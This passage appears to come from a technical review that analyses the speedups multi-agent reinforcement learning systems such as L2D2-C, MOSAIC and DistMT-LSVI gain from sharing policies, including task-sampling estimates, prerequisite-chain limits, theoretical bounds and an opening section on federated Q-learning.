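| 32 | 32 | 12.7 | 22.4 | 17.6 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 16 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

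At the 50% level, the speedup is close to n for 4 and 8 agents but falls short of n for larger groups. A group of 32 is 22.4 times as fast as one agent at that level but only 17.6 times as fast at 70%. It therefore uses about 1.4 times as many agent-hours as one agent to reach 50%, and 1.8 times as many to reach 70%.

The results for two and four agents are too erratic to show much, and Nath and colleagues consider the percentages more representative for eight or more tasks. They conclude that the speedup appears to grow linearly with the number of agents when there are about as many agents as tasks. This is roughly true at the 70% level, where the efficiency stays between 0.55 and 0.61 from 8 to 32 agents, so the speedup is a little over half of n.

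The speedup may be even lower for the last few tasks. The group of eight scored 72.7% after a fifth of the lone agent's total time and 98.7% after half, so its speedup in reaching 95% was between two and five.

Four agents on 16 tasks is the only combination in both sets of runs, and the results disagree. With five seeds, the time advantage was mostly above four for targets over 30%. In the single run, it was 2.9 at the 50% target and 2.7 at 70%. The five-seed result should carry more weight, but the disagreement is a reason not to read much into a speedup slightly above n.

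The two rows with 16 tasks test the hypothesis directly because they hold the curriculum fixed. In those rows, going from 4 to 16 agents raised the speedup at the 50% level from 2.9 to 12.8. The first five rows are not a direct test because the curriculum grows with the group, as in Gustafson's law.

### Drawing tasks at random

The agents in L2D2-C do not divide the tasks among themselves, so some of them inevitably work on the same task. Nath and colleagues do not calculate how much effort this duplicates, but it can be estimated from the rules of the curriculum. The estimate below counts only how soon each task is first met.

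A lone agent that draws one of 16 tasks at random in each slot keeps meeting new tasks at first and then mostly sees old ones. On average it needs

16 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/16) ≈ 54

slots to meet all 16. Since it has only 64 slots, it would miss at least one task in nearly a quarter of runs. In such a run, it could not reach the full score however well it learned.

Twelve agents make 12 draws per slot, so they need about a twelfth as many slots, or 4.5. Because slots come whole, the average is closer to five. In the first slot, however, they meet only

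16 × (1 − (15/16)¹²) ≈ 8.6

different tasks. More than a quarter of the group is working on a task that another agent has also drawn.

Nath and colleagues published one set of draws that they describe as typical, and it fits the estimate. The 12 agents began with nine different tasks, and in the second slot four agents drew the same task. The group had encountered all 16 tasks by the end of the fourth slot, whereas the first agent listed did not encounter its last new task until slot 59. The ratio is almost 15 with 12 agents, so chance in the draws alone can push a speedup above n.

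The speedup holds despite this much duplication because the lone agent repeats tasks just as often. Its first 12 draws also cover 8.6 tasks on average, so random drawing slows both sides of the comparison by a similar amount. A lone agent that took the tasks in order would meet all 16 in 16 slots, and 12 agents drawing at random would be only about three times as fast as that. Twelve agents that divided the tasks between them would need two slots. The n-fold speedup on this curriculum is therefore relative to an agent that can't choose what it practises. That may be a fair description of a robot in the field, but in a simulator someone could schedule the tasks better.

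Random draws may also explain why the group of 32 loses ground between the 50% and 70% levels. In their first slot, 32 agents would cover about 64% of 32 tasks, enough to pass 50% but not 70%. In the next slot, about 64% of their draws would be tasks that some agent had already met.

The estimate is too simple because it assumes that an agent can master a task in one slot. If that were true, a lone agent drawing tasks at random would reach half of its final score in under 30% of the total time, but in the single run with 16 tasks it took 57.5%. Plots of an agent cut off from the others suggest that it only partly trains the mask on its first visit to a task and improves it when the task returns. Later repeats are therefore useful, and they help a group too, since whoever draws the task next can start from the best mask so far. The waste comes from agents starting the same task at the same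 moment.

### More agents than tasks

The ratio of tasks to agents explains much of the difference between the two curricula. In Minigrid, a single agent needs 5.5 slots on average to encounter all three tasks. Twelve agents almost always encounter all three in the first slot, leaving no new tasks for later slots. By this count, the group can be at most about 5.5 times as fast, well short of 12. In the published draws for Minigrid, nine of the 12 agents started with the same maze.

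Nath and colleagues argue that with only one task there is nothing to forget, and ordinary distributed reinforcement learning, in which many workers gather experience for one model, is the best choice. One agent with many tasks needs lifelong learning but no sharing. L2D2-C is meant for many agents with many tasks.

To show this, they compared two L2D2-C agents with two established distributed reinforcement learning methods, DD-PPO and IMPALA, each with two workers. The test cycled through four CT-graph tasks three times. DD-PPO and IMPALA learned quickly but lost what they had learned whenever the task changed. L2D2-C showed no such forgetting, and its agents' scores dipped only slightly at task changes once they could fetch each other's masks. The best of the other methods was a single learner with a separate output layer for each task and a penalty on changing important connections, but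 it has no way to share what it learns. These results show why the masks are useful, but they compare scores on one task at a time and include no measure of speedup.

### Lost connections

L2D2-C would be of little use in the field if it needed a perfect network, so Nath and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 agents and 16 tasks while randomly cancelling a share of the queries. The table gives the average number of messages per agent over five seeds.

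| Queries cancelled | Queries sent | Responses | Masks transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,706 | 187 | 28.4 |
| 50% | 1,356 | 95 | 27.5 |
| 75% | 674 | 51 | 25.0 |
| 95% | 136 | 19 | 15.9 |
| All | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When 95% of queries were cancelled, each agent still received more than half as many masks as before. The group's performance did not drop significantly until communication stopped altogether.

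An agent whose query fails keeps training and tries again later, and it needs only one good answer. With full communication, agents sent about 95 queries and got six or seven responses for every mask they received, so most of the messages were redundant. An agent with 11 peers is also unlikely to lose contact with all of them at once. If each message independently has a 75% chance of failing, at least one of the 11 gets through 96% of the time. A smaller group, or one in which only a single agent knows a given task, would have fewer alternative sources.

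An agent with 64 slots can apparently manage with about 16 masks, or one for every four slots, so the agents could have shared much less often without slowing the group much.

### One server, one backbone and a label for every task

Nath and colleagues did not measure bandwidth or the effect of delays, so it is unclear how long the sharing took. They ran the main experiments on a single server, where messages travel almost instantly. In a single run that linked four agents in two countries, the agents did not appear slower than four agents in the same place.

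The message counts suggest that most of the traffic would be masks unless the group is very large. If a mask takes up one megabyte and a query 100 bytes, then with 12 agents the 95 queries per mask would add about 1% to the traffic. Queries per mask grow with the size of the group, so queries would account for more traffic than masks above around 1,200 agents. Below that, the best way to save bandwidth would be to make the masks smaller, for example by sending one-bit versions.

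Like SKILL, L2D2-C requires every agent to have the same backbone, because the scores refer to connections in a particular random network and would switch on an arbitrary set in any other. For agents with different networks, Nath and colleagues suggest training one network to imitate another's outputs instead.

L2D2-C's strongest assumption is that something outside the system supplies the task labels, on which every query depends. It has no equivalent of SKILL's task mapper. If an agent had the wrong task label, it would request the wrong mask, and the peer with the highest score would send it a policy that performs very well on a different task.

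Researchers have since tried to do without the label. *Statistical Context Detection for Deep Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a way for agents with masks to detect task changes from their own data and recognise tasks they have seen before. The user has to tune how readily the detector reports a change, because both false alarms and missed changes lead to training the wrong mask. *Policy Search, Retrieval, and Composition via Task Similarity in Collaborative Agentic Systems* (2025), by Nath, Peridis and colleagues, replaces the label with a numerical description that each agent computes from its own experience, though the agents still need identical backbones. *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* (2026), which uses the same kind of masks for a single learner, still assumes that tasks arrive one at a time with known boundaries.

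## Tasks that build on one another: MOSAIC

In L2D2-C, a mask could help only agents with the same task. But in many curricula, tasks build on one another. An agent that has learned a short maze already knows the first part of a longer maze that begins the same way. MOSAIC (Modular Sharing and Composition in Collective Learning), which Nath and colleagues built after L2D2-C, lets agents borrow from peers with similar tasks, and it needs no task labels to find them.

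Agents that borrow from one another in this way can solve tasks that an isolated agent never would. But some tasks must then be learned before others, which limits how much a larger group can help.

### From fingerprint to borrowed policy

As in L2D2-C, all agents have the same frozen backbone, but each trains a mask for only one task. Training proceeds in iterations: the agent collects a batch of 512 or 2,048 steps and then updates its mask. At regular intervals it looks for help:

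1. Fingerprint: the agent samples 128 moments from its experience, each consisting of what it observed, what it did and what reward it got. Every agent holds the same 50 random reference points. The agent works out the cheapest way to move its samples onto those points and records the average of the samples that land on each. This list of averages describes the task as the agent experiences it.
2. Query: every 10 iterations (25 in one benchmark), the agent broadcasts its fingerprint and current score. Each peer replies with its own.
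3. Filters: the agent keeps only peers whose fingerprints have a cosine similarity above 0.5 with its own and whose scores are higher. Cosine similarity is 1 for two lists of numbers in the same proportions and 0 for two that have nothing in common.
4. Transfer: it requests the masks of all the peers that remain. An L2D2-C agent took only the best one.
5. Mixing: it combines the borrowed scores with its own. If its own score is r, on a scale from 0 to 1, its mask gets a weight of 0.5 + 0.5r and the K borrowed masks share the rest equally.
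6. Fine-tuning: it continues training its own mask and the weights of the mix, while the borrowed masks stay fixed. Before the next batch of masks arrives, it merges everything into one mask, so its memory does not fill up.

An agent that scores 0.2 and receives four masks starts with a weight of 0.6 on its own mask and 0.1 on each of the others, while an agent that scores 1 puts no weight on the masks of its peers.

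The shared reference points make the fingerprints comparable without a central computer or a trained encoder. On the maze tasks below, the average similarity was 0.85 between related tasks and 0.40 between unrelated ones, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them fairly well. The threshold works less well early on, because untrained agents often produce similar experience whatever their tasks, so their fingerprints can look alike. Requiring a higher score guards against this.

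### Twenty-eight mazes of rising depth

The main test used 28 CT-graph tasks, with one agent per task. The tasks form four families, each with its own set of images and seven mazes with depths from two to eight. A random policy finds the reward in a maze of depth eight about once in 129 million attempts. Each agent trained for 102,400 steps, so even if every step were a new attempt, a random policy would have less than one chance in a thousand of finding that reward.

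The isolated agents, which ran the same algorithm without communication, learned the two easiest depths, made some progress on the third and failed on the rest. Their total return, the sum of all agents' scores, peaked at 9.6 out of 28, and they failed 18 tasks on average. The sharing agents reached 26.0 and failed two. They solved the mazes in order of depth, because agents with deeper mazes could start from policies that already got them part of the way. This order emerged from the rule that agents borrow from similar peers with better scores, and was not set in advance.

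The second benchmark, MiniHack MultiRoom, had 14 tasks in which an agent had to pass through two to eight rooms to reach a goal. The layout changed in every attempt, so an agent could not memorise a route. Agents that shared what they learned reached a total return of 9.04, against 3.96 for isolated ones. Agents lost a little reward for each collision, so their totals started below zero. The sharing group reached zero after 132 iterations and the isolated group after 176.

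The results were more mixed on the 14 MiniGrid tasks, half of which have walls as obstacles and half lava. Nath and colleagues also compared MOSAIC with four central methods, in which one learner trains on all the tasks together. The table gives the number of iterations each method needed to reach a quarter, half and three quarters of the maximum return.

| Method | Final return | 25% | 50% | 75% |
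|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOSAIC, sharing | 11.67 | 55 | 90 | 119 |
| MOSAIC, isolated | 10.78 | 46 | 87 | 291 |
| MOORE (central) | 8.83 | 13 | 24 | never |
| PCGrad with experts (central) | 6.66 | 24 | 54 | never |
| Multi-task PPO (central) | 4.64 | 48 | never | never |
| Multi-DQN (central) | 0.31 | never | never | never |

Up to the halfway mark, the isolated agents were slightly ahead of those that shared. The isolated agents also eventually learned most of these tasks. Sharing helped in the later part of the curriculum, where it cut the time to reach 75% from 291 iterations to 119.

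### Sharing agents against isolated agents

On the mazes, the sharing group scored 2.7 times as much as the isolated group. This ratio compares scores, so it is not a 2.7-fold speedup. It also doesn't show how 28 agents compare with one, because both groups had 28 agents and used the same 2.87 million steps of experience.

The speedup that the n-fold hypothesis is about splits into two factors:

T(1)/T(n) = [T(1)/T_isolated(n)] × [T_isolated(n)/T(n)]

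Here T_isolated(n) is the time n isolated agents need to reach the target as a group, and T(n) is the time n sharing agents need. The first factor is the gain from dividing the tasks. It can be large without any communication, since the summed scores of 28 agents already include 28 tasks learned in parallel. The second factor is the gain from communication, and it is the only one that the MOSAIC experiments measure.

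On MiniGrid, the second factor is 0.84 at the 25% mark, 0.97 at 50% and 2.4 at 75%. On the mazes, it is undefined at the 50% mark because the isolated group never reached it. A lone agent that took the tasks in order of depth and kept what it learned would be a much stronger baseline than 28 agents that cannot learn from each other.

### The longest chain of prerequisites

Computer scientists have a simple way to work out how much a group loses when some tasks have to wait for others. They call the total time for all the pieces of a job its work, and the time for the longest chain of pieces that have to follow one another its span. Chen (2025), in *Scheduling Theory and Parallel Loops*, a set of lecture slides from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives two lower limits on the time that n processors need:

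T(n) ≥ work/n and T(n) ≥ span

The speedup therefore cannot exceed work divided by span, however many processors there are. If a schedule never leaves a processor idle while a piece is ready to run, its running time T(n) is at most work/n + span, which is at most twice the best possible time.

*How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* explains that within a family, the solution of each maze is the beginning of the solution of the next, so the 28 mazes form four chains of seven tasks. If every task takes one unit of time and has to wait for the one before it in its chain, the work is 28 and the span is 7, so no group can be more than four times as fast as one agent. Four agents would reach that limit by taking one chain each, and the other 24 would add nothing. The efficiency of 28 agents would therefore be at most one seventh. For a nearly perfect speedup, Chen advises having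 about ten times as much parallelism as processors, which for 28 agents would take about 280 chains.

Tasks do not take equal times in practice, but this cannot raise the limit, because the total work in four chains is at most four times the longest chain. If one chain takes longer than the others, the limit falls. *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* gives some evidence that this happens. It reports how many steps a single learner, reusing its earlier policies, needed on each of the 28 tasks before it first earned a reward. The totals are about 6,700 steps for each of two families, 12,100 for a third and 38,700 for the slowest, where the three deepest mazes were hard to solve. If these figures represented the time needed to learn the tasks, the largest possible speedup for any group would be 64,100/38,700, or about 1.7. Earning a first reward is not the same as mastery,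 so the true limit may differ, but the slowest family would probably still account for most of the work.

The assumption that each task must wait is too strict, and relaxing it raises the limit here. Isolated agents learned mazes of depths two and three without help, so those could start at the same time. The longest chain then has six tasks, and if all tasks take the same time, the limit rises to 28/6, or about 4.7. MOSAIC agents also take a peer's partly trained mask as soon as that peer scores higher than they do, so neighbouring tasks in a chain can overlap.

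On the other hand, each handover has to wait until an agent asks for help, which agents did every 10 iterations. If knowledge had to pass along a whole chain one maze at a time, the six handovers would take at least 60 of the 200 iterations in a run, whether there were 28 agents or 280.

More frequent queries would shorten the wait, but they can also make performance worse. Nath and colleagues tried intervals of 1, 5, 10, 25 and 40 iterations between queries, and 10 gave the best final result. At an interval of 1, each new batch of masks reset the mixing weights before the agent had time to adjust them. At 25 or 40, agents missed chances to learn from each other.

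### When borrowing does harm

Training one network on several tasks can make it worse at some of them, which is called interference. Suppose one task would improve if a connection became 3 units stronger, and another would improve if it became 2 units weaker. A learner that adds the two corrections strengthens the connection by 1, so the first task improves slowly and the second gets worse. Catastrophic forgetting is interference between tasks that are learned one after the other.

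The central methods in the MiniGrid test were open to interference because they used corrections from all 14 tasks to train shared parts of one network. MOORE, which gives a network several subnetworks and forces them to learn different features, reached half the maximum almost four times as fast as MOSAIC. But no central method got to 75%, and even the isolated agents eventually beat them all. Nath and colleagues speculate that features common to all the tasks gave the central methods their early lead, and that conflicting corrections then kept them from specialising, but they did not measure the conflicts. Their explanation also has to account for why PCGrad stalled, although it was designed to remove the part of each task's correction that opposes another's.

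Separate masks avoid this kind of interference, but an agent that mixes in an unsuitable mask can still harm its own policy. To see how much the safeguards matter, Nath and colleagues removed them one at a time in the maze experiment:

| Variant | Highest total return | Iterations to reach 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Full MOSAIC | 26.0 | 37 |
| No similarity filter | 20.1 | 76 |
| No score filter | 25.6 | 71 |
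| No communication | 9.6 | never |

Without the similarity filter, agents borrowed from better-scoring peers in any family. They learned half as fast and solved about six fewer tasks by the end, though they still did far better than isolated agents. Without the score filter, they also took twice as long to reach the halfway mark but almost caught up by the end, when most peers had good policies. In a third variant, agents gave their own mask a weight of 0.5 regardless of how well they were doing. Their final results were similar, but their scores dropped sharply after each exchange and then recovered.

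These safeguards add to the traffic. A query in L2D2-C contained little more than a label and a score, but a MOSAIC query contains a fingerprint, which on the mazes is about 7,400 numbers, compared with 109,600 for a mask. In a group of 28, each agent sends its fingerprint to 27 peers and receives 27, which together amount to as much data as three or four masks. As with L2D2-C's queries, the total grows with the square of the number of agents, and Nath and colleagues acknowledge that broadcasting to everyone limits how far the system can scale. They measured progress in steps per agent, so these results leave out the time spent on communication.

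Smaller masks would reduce the rest of the traffic, but one-bit masks are too crude for mixing. In *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation*, a learner that stored only whether each connection was on or off had an average performance of 0.75 during training, compared with 0.94 when it stored full scores for the connections. Rounding those scores to −1, 0 or 1 gave a performance of 0.935 and needs only a sixteenth of the space.

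### One learner that reuses its own policies

A single learner can also use what it learned on easier tasks to learn harder ones, provided it keeps its old policies and picks the right ones to reuse. *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* tested this on a version of the same 28-maze curriculum. The learner spent 51,200 steps on each maze, starting with the four of depth two and ending with the four of depth eight. The paper's algorithm, AMSC, computes the same kind of fingerprint as MOSAIC, but it ranks the learner's old tasks against each other instead of applying a fixed threshold. It then uses the similarities directly as mixing weights.

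AMSC scored 0.94 out of 1, averaged over the time it spent training on each task. A learner that started every task from scratch scored 0.22, and MOSAIC, adapted to borrow from its own past tasks instead of from peers, scored 0.81. Most of AMSC's gain came from choosing the right old masks to reuse. When it mixed in the same number of old masks with the same weights but picked them at random, it scored 0.35.

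The score filter had made a group of agents twice as fast, but the adapted MOSAIC did equally well without it. A likely reason is that a lone learner's old policies are all finished, whereas peers in a group are still learning and may have little to offer. So only the group has to judge unfinished policies.

The curriculum also favours reuse, since each maze contains the one before it. On ten robot-arm tasks from a benchmark called Continual World, AMSC scored 0.48 against 0.41 from scratch, and the adapted MOSAIC fell to 0.26. Here borrowing did harm. Results also depend on how researchers measure the benefit. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) defines forward transfer as the effect of earlier experience on how well or how fast a learner does on new tasks. A common formula for it is

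forward transfer = (A_reuse − A_scratch)/(1 − A_scratch)

where A is the average score during training. By this measure AMSC scored −1.21 on the robot tasks, although its average score was higher than the one from scratch. The formula punishes small losses on easy tasks. If a learner scores 0.98 from scratch and 0.95 with reuse, its forward transfer on that task is −1.5.

Other ways of reusing policies also have uneven benefits. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) describes an experiment in which a learner began each new task by following policies from earlier tasks instead of acting at random. This helped on average, but the benefit varied between pairs of tasks. The same paper describes generalized policy improvement, which combines old policies into one that is guaranteed to be at least as good as each of them. It can be used with a technique that immediately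 evaluates old policies under a new reward, but that reward must then be a weighted sum of known features. Neither MOSAIC nor AMSC offers such a guarantee.

The MOSAIC experiments left out the speedup of 28 agents over one, but it can be roughly estimated from a lone learner that reuses its policies. The sharing group reached half the maximum return after 18,944 steps per agent. The lone learner finished its fourteenth maze, the halfway point, after 716,800 steps, so the group was about 38 times as fast, which is more than n. But the lone learner spent its full 51,200 steps on every maze whether it needed them or not, and on the first 14 mazes its score already averaged 0.93 in the first fifth of that time. If it had moved on at that point, it would have been halfway after 143,360 steps, and the group's speedup would be only about 7.6, for an efficiency of 0.27.

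The two experiments had different training settings, and a total return of 14 need not mean 14 finished mazes, so neither figure is precise. The second comparison is fairer, and its figure is above the limit of four from the chains, possibly because the agents start from unfinished policies and don't need help with the easiest mazes. The group's 28 agents used about 530,000 steps in total to get halfway, nearly four times as many as the lone learner would have needed.

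## A proof for N agents and M tasks: DistMT-LSVI

The speedups of L2D2-C and MOSAIC come from experiments on particular mazes, whereas a proof can cover a whole class of tasks. The theorem closest to the n-fold hypothesis is in *Scaling Distributed Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Experience Sharing* (Amani, Pahwa and colleagues, 2023), which cites the ShELL programme as its motivation. In its setting, N agents learn M tasks in episodes, each of which is one attempt at a task from start to finish. The number of episodes each agent needs falls in proportion to 1/N.

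The 1/N factor holds only up to constants and logarithms. When those are included, the theorem guarantees no speedup for ten agents with ten tasks, although the algorithm would probably do better than its guarantee.

### Tasks that arrive without labels

Each task is a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent picks an action in its current state, collects a reward and moves to a next state that depends partly on chance. An episode has H steps. To keep large problems manageable, Amani and colleagues assume that d known numbers, called features, describe each pair of state and action. The reward and the probability of each next state are weighted sums of these features, with unknown weights that differ between tasks. In the simplest case, every pair has its own feature, so a game with 20 states and 5 actions has d = 100.

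In each round, every agent gets one of the M tasks at random without being told which. At the end, every agent must have access, for each task, to a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible.

DistMT-LSVI agents tell tasks apart by how much reward each one offers, whereas L2D2-C got its task labels from an outside source. Amani and colleagues assume that the best achievable total reward differs by more than a constant c between any two tasks, and that the agents know c.

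### One round of the algorithm

All agents run DistMT-LSVI (Distributed Multi-Task Least Value Iteration) in parallel and communicate through a central server. A round has four steps:

1. Explore: the agent plays K₁ episodes, steering towards states and actions whose features it has rarely seen. It records the task's rewards but does not pursue them.
2. Estimate: working backwards from the last step of an episode, it fits weights to its data by least squares and adds a bonus where the data are thin. The result is an estimate of the best achievable total reward that, with high probability, is too high by at most c/8 and never too low.
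3. Compare: the server checks whether the estimate lies within c/2 of those for a task in its table. Two estimates for the same task differ by at most c/8, and estimates for different tasks differ by more than 7c/8, so this threshold separates them.
4. Fetch or learn: if there is a match, the agent computes its policy from the stored statistics. Otherwise it explores for another K₂ episodes, plans again to accuracy ε and sends its own statistics to the server.

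At the end of the round, the server adds the new tasks to its table and sends the additions to all the agents. The statistics for a task are d weights and a d × d matrix for each of the H steps. With d = H = 10, that is 1,100 numbers per task, however many episodes the agent played.

The server never pools samples from different agents. If three agents meet the same new task in the same round, all three learn it from scratch, and the server keeps the statistics of only one. An agent does not reuse its own K₁ episodes when it starts its K₂ episodes. As in L2D2-C, the whole gain comes from dividing the tasks among agents.

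### From the theorem to a speedup

The theorem gives three quantities, in which δ is the probability that the guarantee fails and K₁ and K₂ also contain constants and logarithms:

T = 6M·log(M/δ)/N rounds

K₁ ∝ d³H⁶/c² episodes to identify a task

K₂ ∝ d³H⁶/ε² episodes to learn a task

Each agent needs at most T(K₁ + K₂) episodes, or roughly d³H⁶(1/ε² + 1/c²)·M/N. For a lone learner that takes on all M tasks, Amani and colleagues give d³H⁶M/ε². Dividing the second expression by the first gives a speedup of

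N/(1 + (ε/c)²)

If the tasks differ by much more than ε, this is close to N. At c = ε it is N/2, and at c = ε/√(N − 1) it is 1.

The simplified formula omits the factor 6·log(M/δ). For ten tasks and a 5% chance of failure, that factor is about 32, so ten agents need 32 rounds. The theorem allows each agent up to K₂ episodes of learning per round, or 32K₂ over all rounds, whereas the lone learner needs only 10K₂. Even if identifying tasks took no time, the theorem would guarantee a speedup only with more than 32 agents.

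The algorithm should do better than that, because an agent learns from scratch only when its task is new to the group. Ten agents drawing from ten tasks cover about 6.5 of them in the first round and most of the rest in the next two, so an agent learns from scratch about 1.5 times on average. Each agent still has to identify its task in all 32 rounds. The table shows the resulting speedups in episodes per agent, assuming K₁ and K₂ have the same constants.

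| c divided by ε | K₁ as a share of K₂ | Share of episodes spent identifying tasks | Speedup by the simplified formula | Speedup over a lone learner that takes ten known tasks in order | Speedup over a lone learner with random, unlabelled tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 17% | 9.9 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 4% | 45% | 9.6 | 3.6 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 25% | 84% | 8.0 | 1.0 | 9.4 |
| 1 | 100% | 95% | 5.0 | 0.3 | 9.8 |

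Identification takes up most of the episodes once c is below about 4.6ε, well before the simplified formula gives much of a loss. At that point the group is only about 3.3 times as fast as a lone learner that knows its tasks, and at c = 2ε it has almost no advantage. But a lone learner that runs the same algorithm on random, unlabelled tasks has to identify them 318 times, and that work divides almost perfectly among ten agents. As with L2D2-C, the speedup approaches n when the lone learner has the same handicap as the group.

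The agents could avoid much of this overhead. They already know M, because they need it to set the number of rounds, so they could stop as soon as the server's table holds M tasks, which would take 3.4 rounds on average. At c = 2ε, the speedup over the lone learner with known tasks would then rise from 1.0 to about 4.

All these figures are in episodes. The group would do worse in elapsed time, because the server waits for every agent before it updates its table. On average, about three rounds contain at least one new task, and in those rounds the agents that recognised their task wait while the others play K₂ episodes. The lone learner needs 10K₂ episodes, so the speedup in elapsed time is only a little over 3, even if identification and communication take no time.

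The number of tasks also limits the speedup, however many agents there are. Some agent has to spend K₂ episodes on each new task, and the others can't shorten that, so ten tasks allow a speedup of at most ten. The factor 1/N stops applying once T falls to one round, at about 318 agents in this example.

### What it costs to recognise a task

K₁ has the same form as K₂, with c in place of ε. To identify its task, an agent has to estimate the best achievable reward, which amounts to roughly solving the task.

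This way of telling tasks apart also limits how many there can be. The best total rewards all lie between 0 and H, so M tasks can differ by more than c only if c is below H/(M − 1). With episodes of 10 steps and 101 tasks, c must be below 0.1. Adding tasks therefore requires a smaller c, and K₁ grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tasks. The theorem also does not cover different tasks that have the same best total reward. In the 16 mazes of L2D2-C, a perfect policy earns the same score in every maze, so c would be zero and an agent could never identify its task by this method.

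Other researchers compare how the tasks behave. Brunskill and Li (2013), in *Sample Complexity of Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, studied a single learner that meets a series of unlabelled tasks from a finite set. They assume only that any two tasks differ noticeably in the rewards or transitions of at least one state and action. The learner can then recognise a task from a rough model, usually much sooner than it could learn a good policy, and use everything it recorded on earlier visits to that task.

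Guo and Brunskill (2015), in *Concurrent PAC RL*, extended the idea to many tasks learned in parallel. Their algorithm explores each task, groups the identical ones and pools all the samples in each group, including those from the exploration. The speedup grows linearly with the number of copies of a task until that number approaches S/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴), where S is the number of states and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. For nine states, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the limit is nine million copies. But if recognising a task takes as many samples as solving it, there is no speedup, because the agents finish learning before they start sharing.

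Nguyen and Mehta (2023), in *Adversarial Online Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, prove a lower bound on the number of samples needed to recognize a task. They consider tasks with S states and A actions whose transition probabilities differ by at least λ for some state and action. They construct a set of such tasks for which any method that sees fewer than SA/(180λ²) samples will fail to identify at least one task at least half the time. With 20 states and 20 actions, that is about 220 samples at λ = 0.1 and 22,000 at λ = 0.01. Because λ measures separation differently from c, the result does not show that d³H⁶/c² is necessary, but it suggests that a term growing with 1/c² is hard to avoid.

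The order of the steps can still save many samples. *Near Optimal Best Arm Identification for Clustered Bandits* (Yash, Karamchandani and Ghosh, 2025) studies N agents that each face one of M bandit problems without knowing which. One of its algorithms first solves a few agents' problems completely and collects the best option for each. Every other agent then needs to try only those options to find out which problem it has. In a test with 100 users in six age groups and film ratings as rewards, a refined version used 72% fewer samples than letting every agent learn alone.

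Agents also don't need to know in advance how different the tasks are. Kanakeri, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Data from Clustered LQR Systems*, separate control problems by their lowest achievable cost, much as DistMT-LSVI separates tasks by reward. Their agents first assume that everyone may have the same problem, then drop peers from the group as their estimates improve. Agents in the same group pool what they learn, so m of them can reach a given accuracy with about 1/m as many trials each. Grouping agents wrongly is dangerous because data from a different system can produce a controller that makes the machine unstable.

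### A better lone learner

The single learner's d³H⁶M/ε² and the group's figure are both upper bounds. Their ratio equals the speedup only if both are loose by the same factor, and Amani and colleagues prove no lower bound for either.

The lone learner's bound is loose. It comes from *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* by Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), whose exploration method inspired DistMT-LSVI. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, lists d³H⁴/ε² for a single task of this kind. In *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022) proved that about d²H⁵/ε² episodes are enough when ε is very small, and that any method needs at least about d²H²/ε² in the worst case. With d = H = 10, their method's bound is a hundredth of the lone learner's, the same saving that 100 agents would bring with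 a perfect speedup. A group could use the better method too and might well keep the factor 1/N, but the theorem's comparison does not prove that.

A lone learner also does not always need M times as many episodes to learn M tasks. Wang and colleagues showed that one round of exploration yields enough data to plan for any number of reward functions specified afterwards. If the tasks differ only in their rewards, a lone learner can therefore explore once for all of them, using d³H⁶/ε² episodes. The simplified formula gives a speedup over this learner of at most N/M, which is no gain for ten agents with ten tasks.

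### Twenty agents on Atari games

Amani and colleagues also tested groups of up to 20 agents on Atari video games. Each agent learned ten games in a random order, and they compared the groups with an isolated agent that learned ten games one after another. They scaled the scores so that random play counts as 0 and the isolated agent as 1, and report that the group's average reward grew as about 0.88N. On this scale, twenty agents would score 17.6 times as much as one.

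That is a ratio of scores after a fixed amount of training, not a speedup. The isolated agent may also have scored low because it forgot earlier games, so some of the gain may reflect better memory. To measure speed, Amani and colleagues counted the frames a group needed to reach 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 99% of the isolated agent's reward. Larger groups needed fewer frames, but they show this only in graphs and don't state a speedup.

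The Atari system also differs from DistMT-LSVI in almost every part. Its agents are neural networks, not linear models. To identify a game, an agent trains a small network on it for 10,000 frames, always from the same starting weights, and compares the result with the networks its peers trained on their own games. It then copies recorded experience from the most similar games and trains further on it, with a penalty for changing important connections. In DistMT-LSVI, an agent fetches a finished solution and needs no further training.

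Borrowing from similar games could explain much of the Atari result, but the theorem doesn't cover it. In DistMT-LSVI, two tasks are either the same, and the second agent gets the first one's solution, or different, and it gets nothing. MOSAIC's agents gained most from tasks that were related but not identical. Zhang and Wang (2021), in *Provably Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Model Transfer*, prove that sharing can help in such cases. Their agents combine their own data with everyone's and allow for a known limit on how much the tasks differ. The gain comes mainly from jointly ruling out actions that are clearly bad in every task, and the guarantee is never worse than the one for learning alone.

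## Many learners on one task: federated reinforcement learning

Agents learning a single task can't divide tasks among themselves, so they have to pool their samples, which the agents in DistMT-LSVI and L2D2-C never do. In federated reinforcement learning, agents do this by sharing estimates but not raw experience.

Since 2022, researchers have proved for several algorithms that N agents can each learn from about 1/N of the samples that one agent would need alone. The agents lose this speedup if they communicate too rarely or if their environments differ.

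### Averaging tables of action values

Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, keeps a table that estimates, for each state and action, the total reward an agent will collect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, roughly the next 1/(1 − γ) = 10 steps matter.

When action a in state s brings reward r and leads to state s′, the agent updates one entry:

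Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, ·)]

Suppose the entry is 5, the reward is 1 and the best entry for the next state is 10. With γ = 0.9, the new estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. With a step size α of 0.1, the entry moves a tenth of the way towards that estimate, from 5 to 5.5.

The federated version repeats a short cycle:

1. The server sends every agent the same table.
2. Each agent acts in its own copy of the environment and makes K updates to its table.
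3. The agents send their tables to the server, which averages them entry by entry.
4. The server returns the average, and the agents continue from there.

With 20 states and 5 actions, a table has 100 entries, however many samples went into it.

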